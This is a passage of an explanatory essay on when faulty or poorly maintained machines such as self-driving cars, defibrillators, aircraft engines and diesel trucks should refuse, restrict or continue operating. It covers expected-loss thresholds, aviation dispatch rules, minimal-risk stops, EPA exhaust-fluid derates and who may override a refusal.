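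A defibrillator gives an electric shock to a heart that has stopped pumping properly. L0 is as high as 20 because some patients die even when the device works. L1 is 80 because a device with a weak battery may still deliver a useful shock, and R is 95 because few patients would survive without one. The threshold is 75/60, or 1.25, which no probability can exceed, so using the device would be better than refusing even if it were certainly impaired.

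That result depends on the impaired device being better than nothing. If its fault wasted minutes that a bystander would otherwise spend on chest compressions, L1 might be 110, and the threshold would fall to 83 percent. During a routine check with a spare in the next room, taking the device out of service does almost no harm, so R is tiny and a much weaker suspicion of a fault is enough to justify refusing.

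For the owner with chest pains, R could be higher or lower. If the nearest ambulance is 40 minutes away, R might be 61 on the car's scale, which gives a threshold of 60 percent, and the 31 percent alarm would no longer justify a refusal. If a crew can arrive in eight minutes and start treatment in the driveway, the ambulance may be safer than even a car in good condition, so the car should refuse at any probability. A rule that always lets the car drive in a medical emergency would be wrong in the second case.

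The threshold and λt also determine the date for a schedule trigger. At one hidden fault per million hours, the chance of a fault reaches 10 percent after about 12 years, and at 20 per million, after about seven months. A missed test would therefore not justify refusal within the normal life of the slow-failing part, but it could within a year for the faster-failing one. For a backup such as the second brake controller, the threshold is usually higher than 10 percent, because its loss does harm only if the main controller also fails.

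### When restriction wins

A restricted trip has a loss of S0 if the car is healthy and S1 if it is impaired. Suppose the car can take slower streets. The detour raises the loss for a healthy car from 1 to S0 = 4, and the lower speed cuts the loss for an impaired car from 101 to S1 = 24. The expected loss is then 4 + 20p, compared with 1 + 100p for normal driving.

| Probability of impairment | Drive normally | Take slower streets | Refuse |
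|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 10% | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| 31% | 32 | 10.2 | 11 |
| 50% | 51 | 14 | 11 |

Restriction is the best of the three options when p is between 3.75 and 35 percent. Below that range normal driving is better, and above it refusal is better. At 31 percent restriction is slightly better than refusal, so the alarm that justified refusing when the car had only two choices now justifies taking the slower route.

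A restriction's value can be checked at the refusal threshold, here 10 percent, where driving and refusing are equally bad. If the restricted trip is no better than they are at that point, it will not be best at any other probability, provided that it lowers the extra harm from impairment without removing it entirely. Keeping to slower streets passes easily, with an expected harm of 6 against 11 for driving normally or refusing. But slower driving does little to offset a misaligned camera. If S1 were 94 for that reason, the restricted trip's expected harm would be 13 at the threshold, and the car should choose only between driving normally and refusing.

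Designers also have to make restricted trips possible years before an owner neglects maintenance. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* treats a car's policy after a fault as part of its hardware design. Under its method, a car that must keep driving with reduced capability may need different sensors, computers and actuators from one that only has to stop safely. A maker that paid only for the hardware to stop safely can't later decide to let a neglected car keep driving on slower streets.

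### Flying with known faults

For decades, aviation has allowed aircraft to fly with known faults, within limits that engineers calculate in advance. In the mid-1980s, airliners began to use electronic engine controls with two channels or other duplicated parts. Prescott and Andrews, in *The Safe Dispatch of Aircraft with Known Faults*, explain that airlines kept deciding whether to release these aircraft for flight using rules written for the older hydromechanical controls. Delays and cancellations rose because those rules did not account for the new controls' redundancy. Most of those groundings would have been false refusals.

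Regulators responded with time-limited dispatch, which lets an aircraft fly with certain faults for a set number of hours before someone must repair them. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued its original policy in October 1993, according to its *Policy for Time Limited Dispatch (TLD) of Engines* (2001). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar rule, now in *CS-E Amendment 8* (2025).

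The calculation starts from the rate at which the control system loses control of thrust. The FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014) counts it as a loss of control when, for example, an aeroplane's turbine engine can no longer vary its thrust between idle and 90 percent of its maximum. It allows an average of at most 10 such events per million engine flight hours. That average covers all flights, with and without faults, so a fault may raise the rate well above 10 per million if engines spend little time with it.

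Suppose an engine control system fails to control thrust 6 times per million hours when it has no faults and 80 times per million hours when it has a particular fault. The fault appears about once every 2,000 hours, and mechanics are allowed to leave it unrepaired for 100 hours. Engines then spend about 5 percent of their hours with the fault, so the average rate is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 80, or 9.7 per million hours, just within the limit. If mechanics could leave the fault for 150 hours, engines would spend about 7 percent of their hours with it, and the average would rise to 11.2, above the limit.

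EASA's *CS-Engines Amendment 1* sets out typical categories for flying with a fault. An aircraft may not depart with a fault that raises the failure rate above ten times the allowed average, which here means 100 per million hours. If the rate stays at or below 75, the aircraft may fly for a long interval before repair. If it is between 75 and 100, the interval is short. An engine control with essentially one working channel gets only the short interval, however low its calculated failure rate.

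Under the guidance, the analysis also uses double the requested interval to allow for errors in the analysis, so the control in the example above would qualify for about 50 hours instead of 100. In EASA's worked example, an applicant wants 150 hours for short-interval faults, so the analysis assumes 300. The average then stays within 10 per million as long as the other faults last no more than 2,700 hours, which EASA halves to a permitted 1,350. If the control is new, the example cuts the limits to 125 and 250 hours until service experience has confirmed the predicted rate, which may take 250,000 engine flight hours on large transport aeroplanes.

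Some faults trigger no cockpit message, so mechanics find them only at inspections. EASA assumes that such a fault began halfway through the inspection interval, which is the average case, as in λτ/2. Inspections may therefore be twice as far apart as the time allowed for a fault with a known start. In the worked example, a control with a long record could go 2,700 hours between inspections for long-interval faults.

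Amendment 8 requires more than a low average. It forbids dispatch if one more failure in the electronic control could have a hazardous effect on the engine, and the engine must still meet its standards for threats such as icing, birds and lightning. The crew must also have some indication of any fault that rules out dispatch.

Combinations of faults need their own limits. Prescott and Andrews analysed a small two-channel system in which one component failure left the rate at only 0.018 per million hours, while the loss of a whole function in one channel raised it to 75. Either fault alone would have been acceptable, but with both present the rate was 110, which was above the ceiling, so the aircraft could not leave. A car that assesses a scratched cover, an overdue calibration and a missing update one at a time could approve all three and still be unfit for the trip.

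In a privately owned car, the second brake controller is a good candidate for this method, because losing it removes redundancy and leaves normal driving unchanged. EASA's *Engine Time Limited Dispatch (TLD) and Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* (2015), a proposed memorandum, confines the method to lost redundancy in electronic engine controls and leaves other engine faults to the aircraft's list of equipment that may be out of order at take-off. The scratched lidar is a poor candidate because its range has halved, so it has already lost performance that the car uses on every trip.

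Airlines also have mechanics and a duty to meet the deadline, whereas an owner who ignored the last three service reminders may well ignore a fourth. The countdown limits the risk only if something happens when it runs out. Airlines also spread the extra risk among their passengers, who mostly take turns on engines with faults. With private cars, the same careless owners would use up most of the permitted hours, and their passengers and neighbours would bear most of the risk while careful owners kept the fleet's average low. A limit for each car would be fairer than one for the whole fleet.

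### Refuse, keep running or let the owner choose

Some people would reject the threshold's arithmetic and say that a machine should refuse whenever its maker cannot show that it is safe. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk, and the figures for L1 and R would probably come from a company that loses customers when its cars refuse. A fixed standard is harder to manipulate than a calculation. It may also prevent neglect, because an owner who knows that the car will refuse has a reason to book the service. A threshold calculated for a single trip leaves out that benefit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* applies the same principle to design. It rejects any architecture that would lack a required ability after a fault, and compares costs only among the rest, so no saving can make up for a missing ability.

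The opposite position is that the machine should issue a warning and keep running. People depend on getting to hospital, and the car is only a means to that. A crash leads to an investigation, but a death at home after a refusal may look like an ordinary heart attack, so regulators and makers will tend to undercount the harm refusals cause. The cancelled flights of the 1980s show that strict rules can cause a lot of disruption for little gain in safety. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that engineers derive resilience requirements from the service as a whole before assigning them to vehicles and components. This supports counting the passenger's journey as part of safety, but gives less support to running a faulty car when the service has a spare.

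A third view leaves the choice to an informed owner. The owner knows how bad the pain is, whether a neighbour can drive and how long the ambulance took last time. Those facts determine R, and the car can't measure any of them. Adults may also take considerable risks with their own lives in other settings, and a late service appointment seems a weak reason to end that freedom. But an amber symbol would not be enough to inform the owner. The owner would need to hear something like "there is about a one in three chance that this car can't see far enough for the fast road", and the car would need a sound basis for the number.

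The main weakness of the owner's claim is the risk to bystanders. Suppose that 40 of the 101 units of loss from driving an impaired car fall on people outside it, and that every other loss falls on the owner. An owner who counts only personal losses would weigh a loss of 11 from refusing against a loss of 1 from driving a sound car or 61 from driving an impaired one. That owner would refuse to travel only if the chance of impairment were above 16.7 percent, whereas the threshold is 10 percent when everyone's losses count. In the emergency with the distant ambulance, where the loss from refusing (R) is 61, the owner's threshold rises to 100 percent and the threshold that counts everyone rises to 60. A frightened owner thinking only of personal losses could therefore reasonably choose to drive a car that was almost certainly impaired. Owners are most tempted to put others at risk when their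 own need is greatest, so an owner's consent can settle only the part of the risk that the owner bears.

Issuing a warning and continuing to operate is no better here. At 31 percent, about 12 of the 32 units of expected loss would fall on strangers, who don't receive the warning. Strict refusal protects strangers best, but less than it seems to, because someone with chest pains whose car won't move may drive an old car instead, lose consciousness at the wheel and endanger everyone nearby. R should include that danger too.

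The strict position does worst when there is no substitute. For the defibrillator, refusing adds 15 units of loss even if the device is certainly impaired, and 45 if there is a one in two chance that it is. Defenders of the strict position can reply that strict rules create substitutes, because an operator who expects refusals will keep a spare. This is plausible for a hospital or a robotaxi company, but much less so for a household with one car. The argument for keeping a car running is weak when a taxi is five minutes away, because the passenger can still make the trip.

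Uncertainty about p is not by itself a reason to refuse. If engineers think that p is equally likely to be 2 or 30 percent, the expected loss from driving is the same as if they knew it was 16 percent. Bias does affect the decision, and estimates of this kind tend to be too low. The FAA's guidance lists wrong assumptions of independence among the leading reasons for invalid conclusions in safety analyses, and Bloomfield and colleagues also warn against assuming that failures are independent. According to EASA's guidance, reliability databases leave out failures caused by maintenance errors, which makes them a doubtful basis for predicting what a neglected car will do. Results can also depend on the method. Prescott and Andrews analysed their small system in two ways and got different results.

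A strict refusal rule also requires someone to decide what counts as showing that a machine is safe. The architecture study sets a minimum level of retained performance for each ability, but its published values are only illustrative. The advantage of a strict rule is that people choose the threshold in advance, when nobody is waiting to use the machine.

Errors in estimating the losses matter much more for the car than for the defibrillator. If the true L1 for the car is 201, its threshold falls from 10 to 5 percent, and if it is 51, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The defibrillator should never refuse if L1 is below 95, whatever the value of p, so its designers don't need a good estimate of either. At a 15 percent chance of impairment, the car's best choice is to take the slower streets, with an expected loss of 7. A perfect check would let the car drive normally if it was healthy and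 refuse if it wasn't, which would reduce the expected loss to 2.5. The check is therefore worth doing if the delay adds less than 4.5 to the loss. A two-minute test in the driveway would probably meet that condition on an ordinary evening, but might not if the owner had chest pains.

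## When to restrict: before a trip, during it and by stages

A refusal usually does the least harm before the trip begins. If a car taking its owner to hospital stops in the middle lane of a fast road, the owner still has to find an ambulance or a taxi, and a lorry may hit the car first.

The refusal threshold can be much higher during a trip than before it. In the earlier example, the losses were 11 for refusing, 1 for driving a healthy car and 101 for driving an impaired one, so the threshold was 10 percent. Suppose that stopping on a fast road has a loss of 40. Halfway through the trip, only half of the driving risk remains, so continuing has a loss of 0.5 if the car is healthy or 50.5 if it is impaired, and the threshold is (40 − 0.5)/(50.5 − 0.5), or 79 percent. If an alarm has a 31 percent chance of being real, the car should therefore stay at home if it has not yet left, but if it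 is already on the fast road, it should only slow down and take the next exit. The 40 is an invented figure, but even if a stop in traffic did no more harm than staying at home, the threshold would roughly double to 21 percent, because less of the trip remains.

A car whose sensors or brakes no longer work properly has to stop wherever it is, because driving even one more kilometre is too dangerous. But being stranded at the roadside can also be dangerous, for instance if the owner is fleeing a wildfire.

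A car should check for faults before it sets off, but some show up only after several minutes of driving, as the covered radar did in the Virginia Tech tests. The hospital car could therefore decide again after a few minutes on residential streets, where it can measure its lidar range on real objects and still pull over easily. Its last good opportunity to decide is just before the slip road. A route planner can mark this point in advance, along with similar points before long bridges and tunnels.

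### The minimal risk condition

A car reaches its minimal risk condition by carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Under European Union rules, an automated car must begin the manoeuvre when it can no longer drive itself, reaches the limit of its operational design domain or gets stuck. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 possible reasons for the manoeuvre, from flash ice to a passenger who grabs the controls. Neglect could cause several of them, including hardware faults, software errors and sensors that no longer give reliable information.

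A minimal risk condition is the least risky state available to the car at that moment, and it may still be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin consider the hard shoulder usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway, and a traffic lane usually unsafe because other vehicles approach so fast. In towns, speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stationary cars. The two engineers based these rankings on judgement, not crash data, and they stress that another ordering is possible.

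They also suggest that a car probably shouldn't drive where it couldn't stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can handle the road. This matters more for a neglected car, which is more likely to have to stop. A well-maintained car might reasonably use a two-kilometre bridge with no shoulder, but the hospital car should go round it if the detour is short. The city streets are also better than the fast road for stopping, and they suit a lidar that sees only 60 metres.

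### Five modes and a broken sensor

A car has several options between driving normally and braking to a halt. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme with five modes. The car has a nominal channel, which uses the full set of sensors and driving software, and a simpler safety channel with a few sensors and a network of its own. A third, emergency channel uses no sensors and can only brake.

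| Mode | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | Drives as usual |
| Detour | The safety channel | Drives normally to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort stop | Part of the nominal channel | Pulls over gently, using the safety channel |
| Safe stop | The main controller or main network | Switches off the main controller and pulls over quickly, or stops in its lane |
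| Emergency stop | The safety channel and part of the nominal channel | Brakes at once, without sensors |

Three layers of monitoring determine which mode the system uses. A function monitor checks the sensors and driving software, a controller monitor checks the computer they run on, and a vehicle monitor on a separate processor checks the main controller, the networks, the brakes and the steering.

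Fu and colleagues work through a sequence of three faults that starts when the main lidar sends false distances. The function monitor detects the sensor fault but fails before reporting it. The controller monitor detects this failure, shuts down the driving software that depends on the function monitor and alerts the vehicle monitor, which begins a comfort stop. Then the vehicle monitor fails too. The controller monitor has been sending it regular test questions, and when the answers stop, it triggers an emergency stop, which may leave the car standing in a lane with traffic behind it.

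Fu and colleagues proved mathematically that their switching logic always leaves exactly one working component in control and never deadlocks. The final model had more than a billion possible states, too many for road tests to cover. The verification software found a deadlock in an earlier version after more than ten days of computation. Diagnostic messages had filled the main network and blocked the command to start a detour. The same version had passed when the engineers allowed the network to store only one or two messages instead of three.

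The proof covers the response to a fault, but it assumes that the monitors detect every fault and that only certain combinations of faults occur. Neglect undermines both assumptions. The hospital car's owner probably used the same ice scraper on every sensor cover, so a comfort stop could depend on safety sensors that are also scratched. Those sensors may have had undetected faults for months because the car rarely relies on them.

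The scheme also lacks a slow-driving mode, which would suit the hospital car best. If the lidar's lost range counts as a fault in the nominal channel, the car pulls over, although it could finish the journey at 50 kilometres an hour. The detour mode doesn't help because it is for a car whose main sensors still work fully. A designer who expects gradual wear would need to add the slow-driving mode before the comfort stop, with a speed limit that the car calculates from the lidar's measured range.

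### Before the car moves again

Under the EU rules, a car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator, in the car or at a remote centre, confirm that the cause is gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a person to be involved. Kröger and Brettin explain that in Germany and Switzerland a remote operator reviews the manoeuvre the car proposes and may accept it or choose another. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move a car that cannot move itself.

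These rules work well for fog because it lifts, but a scratched cover will still be a problem after the stop, until someone replaces it. The car then needs a tow or a slow trip to a workshop, and Kröger and Brettin found almost no official guidance on how to choose between them. If the car is standing in a motorway lane, a remote operator might try to move it slowly to the shoulder. But the connection could drop halfway, the faulty car could swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who had been steering around it might not expect it to move. Sometimes moving the car and leaving it where it is are both unacceptably risky.

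A car can pass its self-check with a fault still present. If a neglected cooling system lets the main computer overheat on a long hill, the car may stop, cool down for 20 minutes, pass its checks and then overheat on the next hill. The car should record the first stop and treat the fault as unrepaired until the cooling system passes a test under the same heavy load or a mechanic fixes it. A warning that disappears after a restart doesn't show that the fault was repaired either.

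### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at the same time that some had to wait for an answer.

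This can happen quickly. Suppose 600 cars each request help once an hour, and each request occupies one of 15 operators for a minute. The operators receive 10 requests a minute and can answer 15, so there is almost no queue. If a power cut makes each moving car send a request every half hour, the operators receive 20 a minute, and the queue grows until about 150 cars are standing still. The 450 cars still moving then send 15 requests a minute, which the operators can just keep up with.

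Neglect did not cause the San Francisco stoppage, but a maintenance rule could cause a similar one. A maker might program every car to refuse trips once a software update is 30 days late, and thousands of owners might miss the same deadline over a holiday. A badly set dirt detector could also raise a false alarm in every car in a city on the first frosty morning. Each refusal might look reasonable on its own, but the harm to others grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because two can block both lanes of a street and hold up an ambulance that could have passed one. Kröger and Brettin add that a road shoulder may not have room for a whole fleet.

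Makers can reduce the danger by giving cars different deadlines, releasing new diagnostic software to a few cars first and applying any refusal where the car is parked. Refusals triggered by a maintenance schedule are particularly easy to spread out, because the maker knows their dates months ahead.

### A fluid that drivers could skip

Driverless cars are too new to show how owners respond to restrictions over months or years. Diesel trucks have a record of about 15 years, which includes deliberate neglect and many false alarms.

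Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. Since 2010, most new diesel trucks in the United States, and many tractors and construction machines, have used selective catalytic reduction to remove these gases. The system sprays diesel exhaust fluid into the hot exhaust. The fluid is 32.5 percent urea and 67.5 percent purified water, according to Transport Topics' *EPA proposes end to DEF derates to mixed reception*. Heat turns the urea into ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to produce nitrogen and water.

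NACS, NATSO and SIGMA (2026), three associations of American fuel retailers, say modern systems remove 95 to 99 percent of nitrogen oxides. If a truck runs out of diesel exhaust fluid, its tailpipe emissions of these gases can therefore rise to 20 to 100 times their normal level. The truck can still haul its load, so an owner who doesn't refill the tank saves money while other people breathe the exhaust. The saving is modest, about $1,050 a year for a truck that burns 15,000 gallons of diesel, since a gallon of fluid costs about $3.50 and treats the exhaust from roughly 50 gallons of diesel. Repairs to a broken system can cost much more, which gives owners a stronger reason to put them off.

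The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide whether it could rely on drivers to buy the fluid. Its 2011 guidance, which the retailers quote, called for designs that made it "highly unlikely" that a truck would run for long without it. Tests had shown that lights and sounds got drivers' attention, but EPA concluded that a derate, a forced cut in power or speed, would be more likely to make them refill the tank or repair the system, because few would tolerate driving with reduced power or speed. EPA calls such derates inducements. The retailers have an interest in them because their members distribute more than a billion gallons of the fluid a year, but the reasoning they quote is EPA's.

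The limits became severe after four hours. EPA (2025) lists a top speed of 5 miles an hour (about 8 kilometres an hour) for trucks, coaches, pickups and cars, while farm and construction machines could only idle. A driver who got a warning at noon could be stuck by late afternoon, possibly a long way from the nearest workshop.

This was harder to tolerate because the warnings were unreliable. According to EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Sensor Guidance Letter* (2026), a sensor error in 2021 caused failures across all brands and led to an industry-wide recall. The California Air Resources Board surveyed 33 truck fleets and found that failed nitrogen-oxide or fluid-quality sensors had caused 37 percent of reported derates. No fleet reported a derate caused by poor fluid. The survey was small and didn't measure how often a typical truck derated, but it shows that many owners lost power despite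 buying the right fluid.

A failed sensor should be replaced, but it doesn't prove that the truck is polluting. The old software could impose the same 5-mile-an-hour limit for a broken sensor as for an empty tank. NACS, NATSO and SIGMA report that these false derates were much more common in the first trucks with these systems than in recent ones. Ageing wiring and a shortage of spare parts make false derates more likely as a truck gets older.

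### The longer schedule of August 2025

EPA had already planned gentler derates for new trucks from model year 2027. When it adopted that rule, it said that more notice would encourage maintenance and make operators less likely to disable their emission controls, according to Lockridge (2025), in *EPA Acts to Curb Sudden DEF-Related Diesel Engine Derates*. In August 2025, it offered manufacturers a similar approach for trucks already on the road. The full schedule, in EPA's *Revised Guidance for Light Duty Vehicles, Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2025), starts when the engine confirms a fault, and manufacturers may track it by either distance or hours.

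| Vehicle | First step | Second step | Final step | Earlier limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 650 miles or 10 hours: 15% less torque | 4,200 miles or 80 hours: 30% less torque | 8,400 miles or 160 hours: 25 mph | 5 mph after 4 hours |
| Motor coaches | 3,000 miles or 40 hours: 10% less torque | None | 10,500 miles or 200 hours: 50 mph | 5 mph after 4 hours |
| Pickups and cars | None | None | 4,200 miles or 80 hours: 45 mph | 5 mph after 4 hours |
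| Farm and other off-road machines | 36 hours: 25% less torque | None | 100 hours: 50% less torque, or idle only or no restart | Idle only after 4 hours |

Some published versions of the schedule contain mistakes. EPA's announcement listed the first step for trucks as 100 hours instead of 10. Lockridge reported that the 25-mile-an-hour limit starts after 10,500 miles, the figure EPA's administrator gave when announcing the change, but the guidance sets it at 8,400.

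When a truck reaches 8,400 miles, its software starts checking for an approved moment to apply the 25 mph limit, so the truck does not suddenly slow down on the motorway. Earlier EPA guidance accepted moments such as refuelling, parking and restarting. The final and harshest step can therefore wait until the truck is out of traffic, as a refusal at the kerb does. The earlier torque cuts come in gradually. Off-road machines may also have a short override that restores full power.

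EPA also addressed intermittent faults in off-road machines. If a fault clears, either on its own or because someone used a diagnostic tool, and returns within 36 hours, the countdown resumes where it stopped. An operator therefore can't erase the fault code each day to get another 36 hours of full power. A machine that had already reached the final step either returns to it at once or begins checking for a suitable moment to do so within five hours.

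The system should normally recognise poor fluid within an hour. If the result stays "indeterminate" for eight operating hours, another rule lets the software treat the fluid as poor and start the countdown. This gives a sensor time to recover but doesn't let an owner avoid restriction indefinitely by leaving a broken sensor in place.

The guidance was voluntary, so makers could keep their old schedules or choose stricter ones, and updates took time. Daimler Truck began offering its software in February 2026, for about 330,000 trucks in service. Paccar and Cummins followed in July, and Cummins's updates covered more than 1.5 million engines. EPA proposed abolishing derates in the same month that Transport Topics reported these figures, before almost anyone could see how well the longer schedule worked.

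### From better sensors to no derates

In February 2026, EPA ordered 14 manufacturers to provide data on failures of diesel exhaust fluid systems. By late March, 11 had sent some. Their warranty records suggested that fluid sensors caused a large share of claims and derates, according to EPA's *Trump Administration Announces Latest Action to Address Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) System* (2026). The agency then confirmed that manufacturers could replace urea quality sensors with nitrogen oxide sensors, and that installing approved software for this change on an existing engine would not count as illegal tampering.

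The replacement measures the result that regulators care about. If someone has filled the tank with water, less of the nitrogen oxide reacts and more comes out of the catalyst. The sensor can't distinguish diluted fluid from a blocked injector or a worn catalyst, but all three cause the same pollution. Similarly, measuring a lidar's range can show that it has shortened, but not whether scratches or an ageing laser caused it. The change may not end false derates. The California survey counted failed nitrogen oxide sensors and failed fluid-quality sensors together, so its 37 percent figure doesn't show which kind is more reliable.

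The US Small Business Administration estimated that the March guidance would save operators $13.79 billion a year: $6.7 billion for light trucks, $2.7 billion for heavy trucks and $4.39 billion for farm vehicles. EPA's fact sheet and press release don't show how these totals were calculated. The retailers have asked EPA to publish anonymized data from the manufacturers, which would let outsiders check how many derates were false.

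EPA (2026) went further on 9 July and proposed removing derates and speed limits from new highway and off-road engines. Drivers would instead see or hear an alert and could keep going until it was safe to deal with the problem. Manufacturers would have to make the change by model year 2029 but could make it sooner. The agency is also considering letting them make the same change to engines already in use (EPA, *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027*, 2026).

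EPA argues that sudden losses of speed are dangerous and harm people who depend on their machines. Truckers' groups had made the same complaint about the old limits. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association welcomed the 2025 schedule because drivers would no longer have to park a truck for a long time over a false alarm. Reactions to removing the limits entirely were more mixed. The truck maker International Motors generally supports it, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Comment period for EPA 2027 emissions policy changes ends*. The American Trucking Associations asked for a balance between reliability and environmental progress.

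NACS, NATSO and SIGMA oppose the removal, partly because the false derates occur mostly on old trucks and the new requirement would apply to new ones. They want EPA to let the 2025 and 2026 guidance take effect first and to make repairs easier. Energy Marketers of America, another fuel trade group, agrees that sensor faults and short deadlines are serious problems but argues that they don't show the fluid has failed as a way to control emissions. In August 2025, EPA concluded that its longer schedule would be about as effective as the derates planned for 2027, which weakened the case for removal. If so, owners could already have most of the relief and still be under pressure to refill.

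EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Fleets were still waiting for one on 16 November (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*). On 24 November, truck makers were still preparing for "down-to-the-wire" rules, according to FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026).

### What happens if 2 percent go without

*Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and six other groups, gives two estimates of the harm that removing derates could do. NRDC worked with the consultancy ERM to estimate the tonnage of emissions if 2 percent of heavy road vehicles used no fluid, and EDF modelled a scenario in which 20 percent used none. Both analyses tested rates of 4 and 7 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour for an engine without fluid. The federal limit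 that took effect in 2010 is 0.2 grams.

| Share without fluid | Tonnage estimate by | Period | Extra at 4 grams | Extra at 7 grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ERM and NRDC | 2027–2050 | 2.4 million US tons | 4.3 million US tons |
| 20% | EDF | 2027–2055 | 23.8 million US tons | 42.0 million US tons |

The coalition expects heavy vehicles to emit 11.3 million tons from 2027 to 2055 if derates stay, so the 2 percent scenario would add 21 to 38 percent to that total. It estimates that the extra pollution would cause 16,200 to 37,300 early deaths and $270 billion to $610 billion in health damage. The summary gives 2055 as the end date for both scenarios, but a note to the detailed results shows that the 2 percent tonnage stops at 2050. EDF's estimates are about a fifth lower per year for the same share of trucks, so the choice of model matters, but much less than whether the share is 2 or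 20 percent.

Nobody has measured that share. The coalition chose 2 and 20 percent to show the possible scale of the harm, not to forecast how drivers would behave. EPA's figures don't measure it either. The $12 billion it advertises for the July proposal comes from shorter emission warranties, according to its fact sheet, and the $13.79 billion a year comes from replacing bad sensors, which makers can do while keeping derates. The coalition also complains that EPA didn't try to calculate how much extra pollution its changes would cause.

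Spread over 29 years, the coalition's estimate of the health damage if 2 percent of trucks ran without fluid is about $9 billion to $21 billion a year. Even if ending derates saved another $13.79 billion a year, the harm would outweigh the saving once roughly 1 to 3 percent of trucks ran without fluid. That is a low threshold for a policy that relies on alerts, especially since EPA's earlier tests had found that alerts were better at getting drivers' attention than at making them act. EPA would need good evidence that almost every driver would respond to the alerts, and it hasn't published any.

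### What carries over to other machines

The four-hour limit was too short because it left no time to find a workshop or order a part. A grace period should be long enough for an ordinary owner to arrange a repair, as long as the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. At 4 grams per horsepower-hour and an average output of 200 horsepower, a truck running without fluid releases 3.2 kilograms of nitrogen oxides in four hours, 128 kilograms in 160 hours and 1.6 tonnes in a year of 2,000 hours. Giving a few weeks' grace to an owner who then repairs the truck therefore does far less harm than letting another owner ignore the alert for years.

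Gradual limits also reduce the harm from false alarms. Under the old schedule, a bad sensor could strand a careful driver the same day, while the new one allows about four working weeks before the 25-mile-an-hour limit. But each step must be noticeable. A truck driver feels a 15 percent loss of torque on a hill, but a passenger reading in the back of a driverless car may not. A private driverless car would need restrictions that affect its owner's plans. For example, it could first lose access to fast roads and later accept only trips to a workshop. Very harsh limits may lead owners to disable the monitor, and the maker would then lose its warning of more serious faults.

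The biggest difference is that a truck without exhaust fluid can still steer, brake and see the road as well as before, whereas a car with a scratched lidar can kill someone on its first trip. The truck's pollution harms many people a little at a time, and no single trip makes much difference. The derate works by annoying the driver, not by cleaning the exhaust, so it can wait a few weeks and then become stricter. A speed limit on the hospital car directly reduces the danger from its reduced lidar range, so the car should apply the limit as soon as it measures the reduction.

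The overdue camera calibration is closer to the diesel case, as long as the car can confirm that its cameras still point the right way. The maker could give the owner a month to book an appointment, then keep the car off fast roads, and after three months allow only workshop trips and emergencies. These restrictions would have given the owner a strong reason to get the cameras calibrated before the evening of the chest pains.

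## Who may override a refusal, and how

If a car allows only emergency trips and trips to the workshop, someone has to decide whether a trip is an emergency. An override is a human decision to operate despite a warning, restriction or refusal. If overriding is too easy, the owner will do it every day and never book the repair. But without a usable override, a sick person may be stuck at home, and other owners may disable the whole safeguard.

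### Dividing up the decision

Nobody in the hospital case knows everything that goes into the refusal threshold.

| Who might override | What they know | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant | How urgent the trip feels | How the fault affects the car |
| Owner, if absent | Which services are overdue | How urgent the trip is |
| Trained operator, such as a fleet mechanic | How the fault affects the car | Whether an ambulance is near |
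| Maker's remote staff | The car's measurements and the record of similar cars | Whether the emergency is real |
| Ambulance dispatcher | How ill the caller seems and how soon a crew can come | Anything about the car |

A sensible approach is for the maker to decide in advance which faults allow an override and within what limits. When the system refuses, someone then decides only whether the need is great enough to justify one.

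The most important decision is which faults an owner can override, because an override cancels a rule without repairing anything. A lidar limited to 60 metres will still have that range after the owner presses the button. An override is therefore suitable when the car can reduce the danger in another way, such as by driving slowly, or when the car refused only because maintenance was overdue and its checks have found nothing wrong. It is not suitable for brakes that may fail at any speed.

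The maker must also set how long the override lasts, how much speed or range it restores and what the car records. A passenger's override would naturally last a single trip. Firefighters clearing a hydrant blocked by a car that refuses to move only have to move it a few metres at walking pace with nobody inside, so their override can cover almost any fault outside the brakes and steering. The record should include who used the override, what the car had measured and what happened next.

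### What a passenger can't see

A passenger in a car without controls cannot easily judge a sensor fault. On a clear evening, the passenger can see 300 metres down the road and may well assume that the car's sensors reach as far. A passenger who overrides a refusal also has to rely on equipment that has just failed a check, whereas a driver who ignores a warning can still stop driving if the car gets worse.

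Owners are also unlikely to learn the risk of overriding from experience. Suppose 31 percent of alarms are real and an impaired car crashes on one trip in 1,000. An owner who overrides 100 alarms has a 97 percent chance of never having such a crash, and will probably conclude that the alarms are meaningless.

### The minimum equipment list

Airlines make most of these decisions before anything breaks. A minimum equipment list sets out which items on an aircraft may be out of order at departure, and under what conditions. According to NATA (2024), a US trade association for aviation businesses, the manufacturer produces a master list for each aircraft type, and the regulator approves it during certification. Each airline then writes its own list to suit its equipment and routes, and the regulator must approve that list too. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but not more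 lenient.

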